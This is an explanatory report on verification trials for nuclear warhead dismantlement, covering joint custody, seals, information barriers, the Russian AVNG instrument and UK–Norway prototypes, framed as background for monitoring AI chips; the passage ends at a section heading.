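# Joint custody and sealing in warhead dismantlement verification trials, and what carries over to AI chips

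## What dismantlement verification requires and who tested it

Nuclear warhead dismantlement verification means checking a state's declaration that it has taken nuclear warheads apart. The checking is done by another state or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Arms control treaties have so far dealt mostly with missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and easy to count. Warheads are small, and their internal design is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors therefore have to work from outside a closed container, using detectors, seals and cameras that may stay for months in a building the inspected state runs. Joint custody is a way to prevent the state from altering this equipment and the inspectors from using it to collect secrets, which either could do if it had sole custody. Several groups of states have worked on versions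 of joint custody since 1996. An agreement to limit AI chips would raise a similar difficulty, because its monitoring devices would sit in the inspected state's data centres.

### From one container to two

A nuclear warhead contains fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and high explosive, which sets off the reaction by compressing the fissile material. The warhead no longer functions once workers separate the two, and researchers use this separation as their working definition of dismantlement. NNSA, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, uses it in the *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, an account of fifteen years of trials with Britain. In the simplest model, one container holding both materials enters the process and two containers leave, one with fissile material and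 no explosive, the other with explosive and no fissile material.

Real dismantlement has more stages. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004), a working paper for a treaty conference, describes the usual sequence. Workers bring the warhead to the plant, remove its nuclear part (the "physics package") from the casing, and separate that into a primary and a secondary component and then into individual materials. They store the resulting parts and materials, and may crush or burn parts whose shape would reveal the design.

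NNSA derives five possible measurements from the two-container model. Inspectors could confirm that the first container holds fissile material and no explosive, that the second holds explosive and no fissile material, and that *all* of the warhead's fissile material is in the first. Presence is the easiest to confirm because it requires just a signal above an agreed threshold, but that signal proves only that some material is there. Absence is harder to confirm because shielding can hide the signal. Confirming that all the fissile material is in the first container would settle the most but is the hardest. Inspectors must either search everywhere else the material could have gone, which requires them to define "everywhere", or directly compare what went in with what came out, using technology that NNSA described as not fully developed. Because measurement alone leaves gaps, inspectors also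 need a reliable record of where each container has been.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of more than 25 states, divides the process into fourteen steps, from removing the weapon from its missile or aircraft to the final disposal of its parts. Its *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) places five of these steps inside the dismantlement plant. Inspectors do not see the central step, the dismantlement itself. Instead, they check the room beforehand, monitor its entrances and exits, measure the containers that come out, and check the room again for anything left behind. They also do not watch the weapon move through the plant, so they have to rely on tags and seals that they recheck when it arrives.

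### What inspectors may not learn

Two articles of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limit what inspectors may learn about a warhead's design. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article I forbids them to help or encourage any state outside this group to build or obtain nuclear weapons. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire such weapons, or to seek or receive help in making them. If a British host let a Norwegian inspector learn the design of a warhead, both governments could be in breach, even if Norway had no wish to build a bomb. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the Article I duty logically extends to the IAEA and any other multilateral body.

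National secrecy rules go further than the treaty. They also withhold weapon designs from other nuclear powers, and they cover facts that look harmless. IPNDV expects states to classify even the mass and centre of gravity of a weapon in its container, for example. A plant also has production work and security arrangements to protect that are unrelated to the inspection. An inspector's nationality can matter as much as expertise. When Britain's civil nuclear regulator gained authority over parts of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and dismantles the country's warheads, the Ministry of Defence could give the regulator's inspectors security clearance because they were British, which it could not do for a multinational team.

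The United States and Britain could test instruments on real warheads because their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information. If a protective measure failed, the secret would reach only people entitled to it. Other pairs of states lack this safeguard, so their inspectors have to settle for indirect evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that some uncertainty must be acceptable, because there may be no way to prove an assessment correct unless an inspector can open a weapon and compare it with a clear guide.

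### The working terms

The *host* is the state whose facility, warheads or chips are under inspection. The *inspector* is the state or international body that checks the host's declaration; many documents call it the "monitoring party". If Russian officials came to the Pantex plant in Texas to check that American warheads were being dismantled, the United States would be the host and Russia the inspector.

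*Managed access* is controlled entry to a sensitive site under rules both sides have agreed on. A host might hide a machine under a sheet before inspectors walk through the workshop. The rules can also cover conversation. When American visitors toured AWE's Burghfield plant in a 2002 exercise, briefed staff answered their questions within limits. At Pantex in 2006, the hosts used scripted answers, which protected secrets but at first made the British visitors wonder whether they were talking to real plant workers.

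An *information barrier* combines hardware and procedures to take a sensitive measurement and release only an agreed result. For example, a detector may record a warhead's full radiation spectrum, from which an expert could infer design details. The inspector sees only a green light for "plutonium present" or a red light for "not confirmed".

A *tag* is a mark that is hard to copy and identifies one particular object. The Reflective Particle Tag, for instance, is a patch of clear material with tiny reflective flakes scattered through it at random, and a photograph of the flakes serves as a fingerprint. A *seal* shows whether someone has opened a closure but does not prevent them from opening it. One example is a loop of optical fibre through a container's latch, because cutting the fibre interrupts the light. An intruder can bypass a seal by drilling through the back of the container. A *tamper-indicating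 enclosure* addresses this weakness because its whole surface shows signs of entry. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States put the computer for two of its radiation detectors in a steel box of this kind.

*Chain of custody* is an unbroken record of where an item was and who could reach it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, chain of custody is meant to give confidence that the items leaving the process "have originated from the object authenticated at the beginning". Suppose inspectors tag and seal a container in a store, and the host moves it overnight. If the inspectors find the same tag and an intact seal in another building the next morning, they can treat it as the same container with the same contents, though they did not see it move. Britain already used tags and seals this way to make sure that a warhead arriving for disassembly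 was the one that had left the stockpile, but in that case the same government applied the seal and relied on it.

Under *joint custody*, neither side can reach a device or item without the other seeing it or finding out afterwards. For example, a cabinet can carry one seal from each side, so that neither side can open it alone without breaking the other's seal.

*Authentication* is how the inspector gains confidence that the equipment is unaltered and gives true results, for example by placing a known radioactive source in front of a detector and comparing the reading with the expected value. *Certification* is how the host assures itself that the equipment is safe, secure and will not leak secrets. A host might check that the detector contains no radio transmitter and cannot produce a spark near high explosive. The two processes can obstruct each other because each side would like to be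 the last to handle the device. In the British papers, authenticating a warhead also means confirming that an object is what the host declared. At a 2009 workshop, American and British specialists found that different professional communities understood "authentication" differently.

### Two chains of custody

The first chain of custody covers the warhead, from the time inspectors accept a container as holding a declared weapon through storage, dismantlement and the storage of the parts. The second covers the equipment that checks the warhead. It starts much earlier, when the device is designed and built, and continues through shipping, installation and every night the device spends in the host's building, until the last reading.

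The first depends on the second because inspectors never see the weapon and must rely on a device for most of what they know about it. Suppose a camera watches a store of sealed containers, and the host can open the camera and replace its memory. The pictures of an undisturbed store may then be last week's. If the host has also learned to copy the seals, the containers and seals look right and the record has no visible gap, yet the inspectors have no evidence of what happened that week. They cannot easily recover, because they may not open a container to check that the weapon is still inside. Tampering with the equipment may raise no alarm, whereas a broken seal on a warhead container at least raises one that the two sides can investigate.

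In its 2004 working paper, the United Kingdom called vulnerability to tampering a major concern for several of the techniques it was considering, noted that camera images would need authentication, and reported studies of tags and seals for inspection equipment as well as for warheads. The chain of custody over equipment also protects the host. An inspector left alone with a detector after certification might add a memory chip and take away the spectrum that the information barrier was meant to withhold. Sole custody of the equipment by either side would therefore defeat the purpose of the other side's checks.

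The seal on a camera is also equipment that needs protection, which creates a regress. In practice, the regress has to stop at something that both sides can examine directly or that the inspectors can carry home, which is one reason to prefer simple devices. Neither chain of custody, however well it holds, proves that the first container held a real warhead, so a perfect record could end with the dismantlement of a dummy. This is called the *initialization problem*.

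### Five programmes

Most of the practical experience with these procedures comes from five programmes.

| Programme | Dates | Members | Main exercise or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996–2002 | United States, Russia, IAEA | Measuring system with an information barrier; draft model agreement |
| US–UK cooperation | From 2000 | United States, United Kingdom | Warhead Monitored Dismantlement exercise, Burghfield, November 2011 |
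| UK–Norway Initiative | From 2007 | United Kingdom, Norway; VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, took part | Monitoring visit in Norway, June 2009 |
| Quad | From 2015 | United States, United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden | LETTERPRESS simulation, RAF Honington, 2017 |
| International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification | Launched December 2014 | More than 25 states, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation | First exercise: a one-day walkthrough towards the end of its first phase (2015–2017) |

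Only the Trilateral Initiative's members drafted terms for states to sign. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, says that by November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model under which they would submit fissile material from weapons to permanent IAEA monitoring. The Bush and Putin administrations then let the effort lapse, and no agreement followed. The initiative also covered less than dismantlement. The members considered having the IAEA confirm that items were warheads or warhead components, but chose to accept classified forms of fissile material without trying to establish what they were.

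The other four programmes were research. The US–UK teams came closest to a real dismantlement. In 2011 they followed a detailed mock-up, with actual fissile material and simulated explosive, as it was dismantled in a working nuclear facility. The UK–Norway teams could not do that without conflicting with Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They exchanged roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-weapon state, and built their imaginary warhead around cobalt-60, a radioactive metal with no use as bomb material. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes a multi-year simulation that built on both earlier programmes. IPNDV worked mainly through expert groups, which produced more than 50 papers in the first phase.

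IPNDV assumed that the host would comply fully and cooperatively, and in the US–UK exercises, close allies played fictional countries. Research exercises like these can show whether a procedure is workable in a real plant, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would catch a host with years to prepare and a strong reason to cheat.

The United States and Russia currently have no inspection practice to build on. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the two countries halted on-site inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and New START, the treaty that provided for them, expired on 5 February 2026. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps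 towards limits on arsenals.

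## The Trilateral Initiative's measuring system and the problem of who supplies it

To accept plutonium in classified forms, such as weapon components, the Trilateral Initiative needed measuring instruments with information barriers. Experts from Russia, the United States and the IAEA began work on them in December 1997. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the main instrument, the AVNG (an attribute verification system that uses neutrons and gamma rays). Russian scientists finished it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. By then the IAEA had dropped out, and nobody had settled how an inspector could trust an instrument that the host had built or examined in private.

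### From sealed container to reactor fuel

*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), gives the planned order of steps. Inspectors would check a container's contents, and the container would then go into monitored storage under seal. Later the host would take it to a conversion plant, where inspectors would check it again before workers turned the plutonium into a form with no classified properties. A last measurement would follow. Shea also describes what the inspectors could watch at the plant.

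| Stage | Host's part | Inspectors' part |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement | Loads the container into an instrument in the host's own building | See the container go in, check its tag and seal, read a pass-or-fail result |
| Storage | Runs the store and guards it | Rely on seals and monitoring devices to show that the container stays closed and in place |
| Arrival at the conversion plant | Delivers the sealed container | Check tag and seal, read a second pass-or-fail result |
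| Conversion | Does the work out of the inspectors' sight | Monitor everything that crosses the plant's perimeter, and go inside once a year under managed access |
| Final measurement | Presents plutonium with no classified properties | Measure it fully by ordinary IAEA methods, then seal it for storage or for transport to a fuel plant |

On the yearly visit, inspectors would look for warhead components piling up inside the plant and for undeclared openings in the perimeter. The working group thought this practical only if the host built the plant to architectural plans that all sides had agreed on.

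Inspectors would re-measure only a sample of the containers. As a working rule, the group assumed that the removal of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, and it chose sample sizes on that basis. In a separate agreement in 2000, Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, 1 per cent of which is 340 kilograms.

The two leading candidate sites were Russia's Fissile Material Storage Facility at Mayak and the K-Area store at Savannah River in the United States. An IAEA progress statement (2001) also names a uranium plant at Lynchburg, Virginia. According to Shea, the parties had essentially agreed on the initial arrangements for Mayak and Savannah River by the end of the Initiative, though some details still needed negotiation.

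At Mayak, the AVNG would have stood in a Russian building, in the possession of Russian staff between inspections. The IAEA would have relied on the cabinets to reveal tampering, and the specification required them to show signs of entry as ordinary IAEA equipment does. For the stored containers, American laboratories were developing simple radiation detectors that would sit at each storage position and show that something radioactive was still there. Langner and colleagues thought these detectors would also reduce the chances for diversion, because staff would move containers less often to re-measure them. The laboratories were also working on signal splitters, which would let the facility use the same expensive detectors for its own accounting without degrading the signal that reached the IAEA's equipment.

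### Inside the AVNG

The experts first looked for a measurement that inspectors could see in full without learning a secret, and found none. They settled on *attributes*, which are yes-or-no statements about an item. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses), and weapon plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with little plutonium-240. The three agreed attributes were that plutonium is present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and that the mass of plutonium is above a threshold. Whether a component meets these limits can be disclosed even when its exact ratio and mass are secret. In 2001 the parties had not yet fixed the mass threshold and expected it to vary between inventories. The Russian builders used a threshold of 2 kilograms.

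The first two answers come from high-resolution gamma spectrometry. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector made from a very pure germanium crystal can separate energies that lie close together. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) explains that the AVNG confirms the presence of plutonium from its characteristic energies, then compares the intensities of the two isotopes' gamma rays in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts.

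The mass comes from neutron multiplicity counting. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, whereas other reactions in the container release neutrons one at a time. The rate at which neutrons arrive in groups therefore indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. Other isotopes contribute a little, which the full calculation takes into account. The gamma measurement gives the share of plutonium-240 in the mixture, so in simplified form:

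total plutonium mass ≈ plutonium-240 mass ÷ plutonium-240 share

If the counter indicates 227 grams of plutonium-240 and that isotope makes up 6.5 per cent of the plutonium, the container holds about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and passes. Because this calculation needs both measurements, some classified data has to stay in memory briefly. The specification called for the two detectors to run simultaneously to shorten that time.

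The information barrier is a small room, 3.7 by 2.55 by 2.2 metres, with one compartment for the detectors and another for the electronics (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005, *Progress of the AVNG System*). The walls block radio signals, and infrared sensors detect anyone who enters. Inside, 164 helium-filled tubes in three rings surround the container and detect roughly 30 per cent of the neutrons. Only the operator's panel is outside. Fibre-optic cables link it to the room, and it has three pairs of red and green lamps, one pair for each attribute (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG*).

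The AVNG has two modes. In *secure mode*, operators see only the lamps. In *open mode*, which is for unclassified material, a monitor also shows the gamma spectrum, the neutron data and the calculated values. Operators cannot choose the mode. Containers of unclassified material have two grooves cut around them, and the system allows open mode only if light sensors inside the neutron counter detect the grooves. If someone opens a door in secure mode, the system shuts down and the measurement data disappear, because the computers have no permanent memory.

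Open mode exists for the inspector's benefit, since correct results on known material are a reason to trust the lamps later. This holds only if the instrument works identically in both modes, so the builders used two computers. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that signals about the type of container go only to the control computer. The measurement computer sends results to the control computer but receives nothing back about the item, so its program cannot produce false results in response to a missing groove.

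A host could still cheat in at least one way. The measurement computer processes radiation data that can show whether an object is test material or a weapon component. The AVNG's test sources were plutonium dioxide powder, while plutonium weapon components are metal, and an American system built in 2000 checked for that difference. A host could in principle write software that gave true results for oxide and false ones for metal. Inspectors would have to discover this by examining the software, which is a good reason to keep it as small as the specification required.

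Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument with samples of the material they intend to check, but here they could not verify such samples without learning secrets. The experts therefore had to choose methods that would work with unclassified reference material, even if it differed greatly from the real inventory. At each start-up, the AVNG's operators measure a container of calibration sources, including californium-252 for the neutron counter, and then an empty container to record background radiation. The control computer blocks any measurement of plutonium until both steps have succeeded.

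### The August 2000 demonstration

American laboratories built two prototypes before Russia started on the AVNG. They showed the first at a Trilateral Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. It ran partly on standard IAEA software on a desktop computer. The United States never certified it for sensitive items (White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*).

The United States certified the second and used it on a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 14–17 August 2000. The demonstration was formally outside the initiative, although many of the same American and Russian experts took part. The system measured six attributes in about an hour: the three Trilateral ones, the plutonium's age, the absence of oxide, and the object's symmetry. The mass threshold was 500 grams because the United States had already declassified the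 fact that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least that much.

The demonstration went as follows:

1. The hosts started the system after the first Russian visitors had arrived.
2. They measured the background radiation, calibrated the gamma detectors and checked the neutron counter.
3. In open mode, they measured two unclassified sources: an asymmetrical arrangement of plutonium metal plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide.
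4. They switched to secure mode and measured the weapon component.
5. Still in secure mode, they re-measured one of the two known sources. The Russians chose the oxide.
6. They showed that an attempt to breach the information barrier made the system shut itself down.
7. They switched the system off and secured it.
8. The visitors could then approach the equipment and question the technical experts.

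The fifth step was the most useful for an inspector. If the Americans had wired the display to show all green lamps in secure mode, testing the oxide would have revealed it, because the oxide should fail the test for absence of oxide. The Russians also chose the source themselves, although they had only two options.

The rest of the evidence depended on the host. Johnson's *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration* states that all the authentication sources were regular assets of Los Alamos, so the Russians had no plutonium standard of their own to compare with the American figures. They came close to the equipment only after it was switched off. According to White, the Americans documented the system extensively "as if it was to be authenticated by the Russian Federation". The demonstration showed that a host could measure a weapon component in front of foreign visitors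 without revealing its secrets, but it was much weaker evidence that the visitors could have detected a rigged instrument.

### Building the AVNG in Russia

The parties signed the contract to develop, test, certify and demonstrate the AVNG in Vienna on 30 November 2001. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built the system, and the United States paid for it under a bilateral agreement on warhead safety and security. After the initiative closed in 2002, work continued without the IAEA. In July 2005, Budnikov and colleagues reported that the main structures were ready and that VNIIEF was waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. The analysis software was adapted from programs from two American laboratories. The team assembled the complete system in 2009.

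Russian specialists made four reference plutonium sources and certified them under national measurement rules. A second Russian institute then checked them using gamma spectrometry, neutron counting and heat measurements. Thron and colleagues report that the Americans received the data from these checks and confirmed the analysis. The second institute sealed the sources in their containers, and staff checked the seals again at Sarov.

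The demonstration took place over three days in June 2009. The American observers never saw the AVNG directly. They sat in a conference room in an open area of the institute and each afternoon watched a video of the morning's work. To show that the video was genuine and recent, the Russians filmed objects that the Americans had handed over that day, such as an airline baggage tag. The observers also telephoned requests to the secure area at moments of their choosing. For example, they asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They later checked the recording for the responses.

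*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that a 3.5-kilogram source of weapons-grade composition lit three green lamps. Two 1-kilogram sources had too little mass to pass. One had the same isotopic ratio as the larger source, and the other also had too much plutonium-240. An "imitator" emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lamps were correct every time. The operators also opened doors during measurements, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed. At the observers' request, the operators tried to calibrate the system with the empty container, and it correctly rejected the calibration.

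For the secure-mode test, the operators filled in a groove on the container of a known source so that the sensors would treat it as classified. The AVNG therefore did not measure a classified item at the demonstration, whereas the American system did in 2000.

The listed measurements also left out the most demanding of the four sources. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Bulatov and colleagues, 2010) gives its mass as 2,006 grams and its isotopic ratio as 0.107, close to both thresholds. In the earlier acceptance tests, the neutron-counting result differed from this source's certified mass by 4.5 per cent, or about 90 grams. An error of that size could put the measured mass on either side of a 2-kilogram threshold. *Testing the AVNG* records that the team had tried the thresholds on several multi-kilogram sources before the visit, but the observers' own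 evidence came from items that were easy to classify. A working agreement would need a threshold well away from the expected masses, or a rule for borderline results.

Thron and colleagues concluded that authentication of this kind gives layers of confidence but not absolute assurance. The video checks, for instance, were good evidence of when the operators did something, but could not show whether the software in the measurement computer was the version the Americans had discussed.

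### Why each side's check spoils the other's

If the IAEA ships a detector to Mayak, Russian security officials have to consider that the inspectors may have added a transmitter or a hidden memory chip, so they examine it privately in a laboratory. When they return it, the IAEA has to consider that the Russians may have altered it to give false results. But if IAEA technicians then open it to check, they could add a chip themselves, so the Russians would need to examine it again, and the IAEA would again have reason to doubt it. Repeating the checks does not help, because only the side that last had the detector to itself can trust it.

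*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) identifies this conflict between certification and authentication as the central difficulty. The sides disagree much less about what makes a good instrument. Ten of the paper's fourteen design principles serve both purposes, including simplicity, open design and parts that either side can inspect fully. Neither side wants a component that only the other understands. The conflict is mostly about who has had unsupervised access to the device, and better engineering can reduce it but not eliminate it.

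The same conflict arises when the equipment needs repair. Both American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available, and the teams spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. A one-way data barrier would assure the inspector that the host was only reading the codes, but the inspector would have to trust that barrier too.

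MacArthur and colleagues also observe that the two sides seem to need different levels of confidence. The host wants certainty that nothing secret will leak, while the inspector has to accept "appropriate" confidence. They give two reasons why this may be fairer than it looks: either side can veto a design, and a host who abuses its position will soon be the inspector on a return visit. The second reason does not apply to the IAEA, which would never be the host because it has no warheads. They also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, so their argument does not cover an uncommitted host, the kind an inspector has most reason to worry about.

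### Four supply arrangements

**The host supplies the equipment.** This option protects secrets best, and the August 2000 system used it. The Trilateral parties also expected each country to manufacture the instruments used on its own territory. The weakness is that the inspector receives a finished device and has what MacArthur and colleagues call an "often very constrained" chance to examine it. Tests with known material help less when the host also owns the material. One proposed remedy was an electronic pulse generator, which the inspector could connect in place of the detectors to feed in signals the inspector had chosen. This would test everything except the detectors, but as of 2012 nobody had examined in detail how a host would allow it.

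**The inspector supplies the equipment.** In most ordinary IAEA inspections, the IAEA designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host can certify it. According to an IAEA briefing on jointly used equipment, the equipment usually stays under IAEA or common seals, and the facility cannot reach it without the IAEA present, which can cause trouble when something breaks. With warhead material, the host would insist on more control. Mayhew writes in *Verification Is Possible* that Russia and the United States would have examined IAEA equipment by undisclosed methods. If they rejected a unit, they might not have given a reason or returned it. The IAEA could not then tell a real security concern from an excuse, and the host would have had unsupervised access to any unit that passed.

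White describes a variant meant to avoid relying on equipment made by either side. Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories built a system largely from commercial hardware and software, on the theory that a third party's products are less likely to contain hidden functions planted by either side, especially if the buyer does not reveal what they are for. This made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because commercial products have many functions that the task does not need and their makers rarely publish the design. The software filled about 400 megabytes, whereas each computer in the 2000 system ran from an image the size of a floppy disk. The team also calculated an 82.5 per cent chance that the hardware would run for ten years without a replacement part. That is good for a laboratory instrument, but it leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that someone will have to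 open the device and both sides will have to re-establish trust in it.

**Both sides supply it jointly.** If they agree on every part and watch the work together, both should understand the whole design. But knowing a design does not prove that a particular unit matches it, especially after months in the host's building. For example, the Americans knew the AVNG's design well and had provided much of the equipment inside, but Russians assembled it and kept it in a secure area that the observers did not enter. MacArthur and colleagues count the AVNG as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

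**The builders make duplicate units.** The host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for use and takes at least one other home to dismantle, and the two sides keep the rest under joint seal as spares. This arrangement comes closest to resolving the deadlock, because the host can check every unit and the inspector can examine a copy without touching the one in use. It costs more, though, and depends on unbroken custody of every copy, because a host could defeat the random selection by swapping the chosen unit afterwards. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that the practicalities were "not well understood".

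Duplicate units work best with a joint design, because the inspector needs a trusted blueprint to compare with the dismantled copy, so a sensible agreement would combine the two. Equipment supplied by the host alone seems acceptable only where the inspector can test it independently, and equipment supplied by the inspector alone only where it will measure nothing secret.

### What the parties had settled by 2002

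According to Mayhew, the working group agreed that all three parties would have to help design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment, and that authentication would have to continue for as long as it was in use. In principle, this ruled out either side supplying the equipment alone. With production in the host's country, all three parties would probably have had to supervise a Russian or American workshop, but the group did not develop a working procedure. At the 2014 seminar in Vienna, Shea still listed as unresolved the question of how one party could authenticate an instrument without making it less credible to the others.

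The working group's 2002 final report sounds more confident. As quoted by Shea, it "found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from undertaking a verification mission". That is reasonable for the measurements, since the prototypes had shown that an instrument could test attributes behind a barrier, but too generous if it includes authentication. There was not yet a finished AVNG for IAEA inspectors to authenticate, and the IAEA would still have had to authenticate for itself the one that Russia completed in 2009.

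The group had developed its measuring method only for plutonium, although the initiative also covered highly enriched uranium. There was no official cost estimate, but one unofficial figure was 10 million dollars a year. The parties also disagreed about when plutonium would be so hard to recover that monitoring could stop. In parallel talks on plutonium disposal, American experts thought that mixing the plutonium into glass with highly radioactive waste would be enough, while Russian experts argued that a state could undo this too easily.

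Mayhew blames the end of the initiative on a loss of political support, and thinks the parties could have resolved these disputes with more time. The separate plutonium agreement of 2000 had already drawn attention away. A different American team negotiated it, and the IAEA heard of it only when the talks were almost over. The Bush administration then declined to support the disarmament programme that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which called for completing the initiative. The Putin government was also less interested than its predecessor. By September 2002, after 98 trilateral meetings and other events, the two governments had declared the work a success and left further steps to individual agreements with the IAEA. Mayhew adds that the initiative was easy to abandon because it was a feasibility study to which neither country had committed any plutonium.

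## Designing and building an instrument together

The Trilateral members agreed in principle that all the parties should help make the equipment, but they never worked out how. Britain and Norway tried it on a smaller scale. In 2007 their laboratories began designing an information barrier together, mainly to learn how two states could trust the same device. Joint design made the device easier for both sides to check, but it did not remove the need for custody.

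### One design, two prototypes

NNSA points out that partners who design a system together can plan from the start for both certification, which checks that the instrument protects secrets, and authentication, which checks that its results are genuine. Otherwise someone has to do one of these checks on an instrument whose makers planned only for the other.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the first version. A germanium detector, the type the AVNG also used, feeds an electronic unit that records the energies of the gamma rays. A program checks whether they match the declared material. The unit shows a green light if the material is present and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes everything it collected. It is light, inexpensive and battery-powered, whereas the AVNG filled a small room. The designers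 used ordinary commercial components and divided the system into modules so an inspector could easily look for unauthorised changes.

AWE built one prototype of the design in Britain, and two Norwegian institutes built another. Building the design twice is a useful test of the drawings, because two teams will probably fill any gap in a specification differently, and their units may then give different results for the same source. The partners tested both prototypes under an agreed programme and used them successfully in the June 2009 exercise.

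These prototypes were designed to detect cobalt-60 as a substitute for plutonium. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the substitution allowed the participants to discuss every technical problem freely. It also made the measurement easier, since cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while plutonium emits many weaker ones, some close together in energy.

### From cobalt to plutonium

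After 2010 the team adapted the unit to plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the new version tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The AVNG tested the inverse ratio against a limit of 0.1, equivalent to ten parts of plutonium-239 to one of plutonium-240. Unlike the AVNG, the new unit did not test for a minimum mass, so a smaller piece of similar plutonium could produce the same green light as a weapon component.

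In autumn 2012 the team took the unit to a licensed nuclear facility at Dounreay in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, were present. The team measured plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams, with a range of isotopic ratios, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 the team tested the improved version on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

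The team used the results to estimate how often the unit would give a false positive (green for plutonium that fails the test) or a false negative (red for plutonium that meets it) in a laboratory. The 2015 paper does not give the rates. If the false-negative rate were 1 per cent, for example, the chance of at least one wrong red light among 100 genuine containers would be about 63 per cent, and the inspectors would not be allowed to open the container to find out why. As with the AVNG, errors are more likely when the plutonium's ratio is close to the threshold, and the host keeps the exact ratio secret. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore saw interpreting results from unknown objects as the next challenge.

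The partners published the algorithm, and Norwegian researchers later re-examined it with gamma-ray data from the development work. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues reported discrepancies in how the program fits the peaks in a spectrum. They also judged that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined whether other radioactive sources, which a host might add on purpose, could spoil the result. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues tried the algorithm on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those of a standard analysis program, apart from some discrepancies that the researchers traced partly to these substances. The algorithm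 had faults even though experts from two governments had approved it, so agreement on a design is limited evidence that the design is right.

The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly language to see which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions perform the same mathematical analysis. Ada is a high-level language that people can read fairly easily, but a compiler translates it into the binary code that the processor runs, so an inspector who has approved the text must also trust the compiler. Assembly language corresponds closely to the binary code but is laborious to read. The 2015 paper does not conclude which version is easier to authenticate.

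### What inspectors could check, and when

Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to exchange any module, and could then examine modules thoroughly for alterations. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that every module except the one that processes the data could be available for further checks after a measurement.

The exception probably exists because this module has held the warhead's spectrum. The unit deletes its data after each result, but the host would have to be certain that a well-equipped laboratory could not recover any trace, since it would discover a mistake only after the secret had left the country.

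The exception is awkward for inspectors because the data-processing module is the part that a cheating host would most want to alter. They have to check it before it measures anything secret, then make sure that nobody gets access to it until the light comes on. If the module will be used again a month later, it has to stay in the host's building until then, where the inspectors can rely only on seals and surveillance. Since the module is cheap, the parties could instead fit a new one for each visit and destroy the old one while both sides watch. They would then have to guard each module for less time, but they would also have to guard the stock of new ones.

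The 2009 exercise did not try any of this. The host supplied the equipment, and the players assumed that both sides had already approved it. After a further exercise at AWE in December 2010, with Norway as the inspector, the partners concluded that managed access must cover equipment as well as people, through deployment, operation and retrieval. The inspectors in that exercise also could not judge whether the host might deceive even a trustworthy detector from outside, for instance with a hidden radioactive source, because the host would not discuss how it had built its containers and they knew little about the room where the detector would stand.

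### Templates, keys and enclosures

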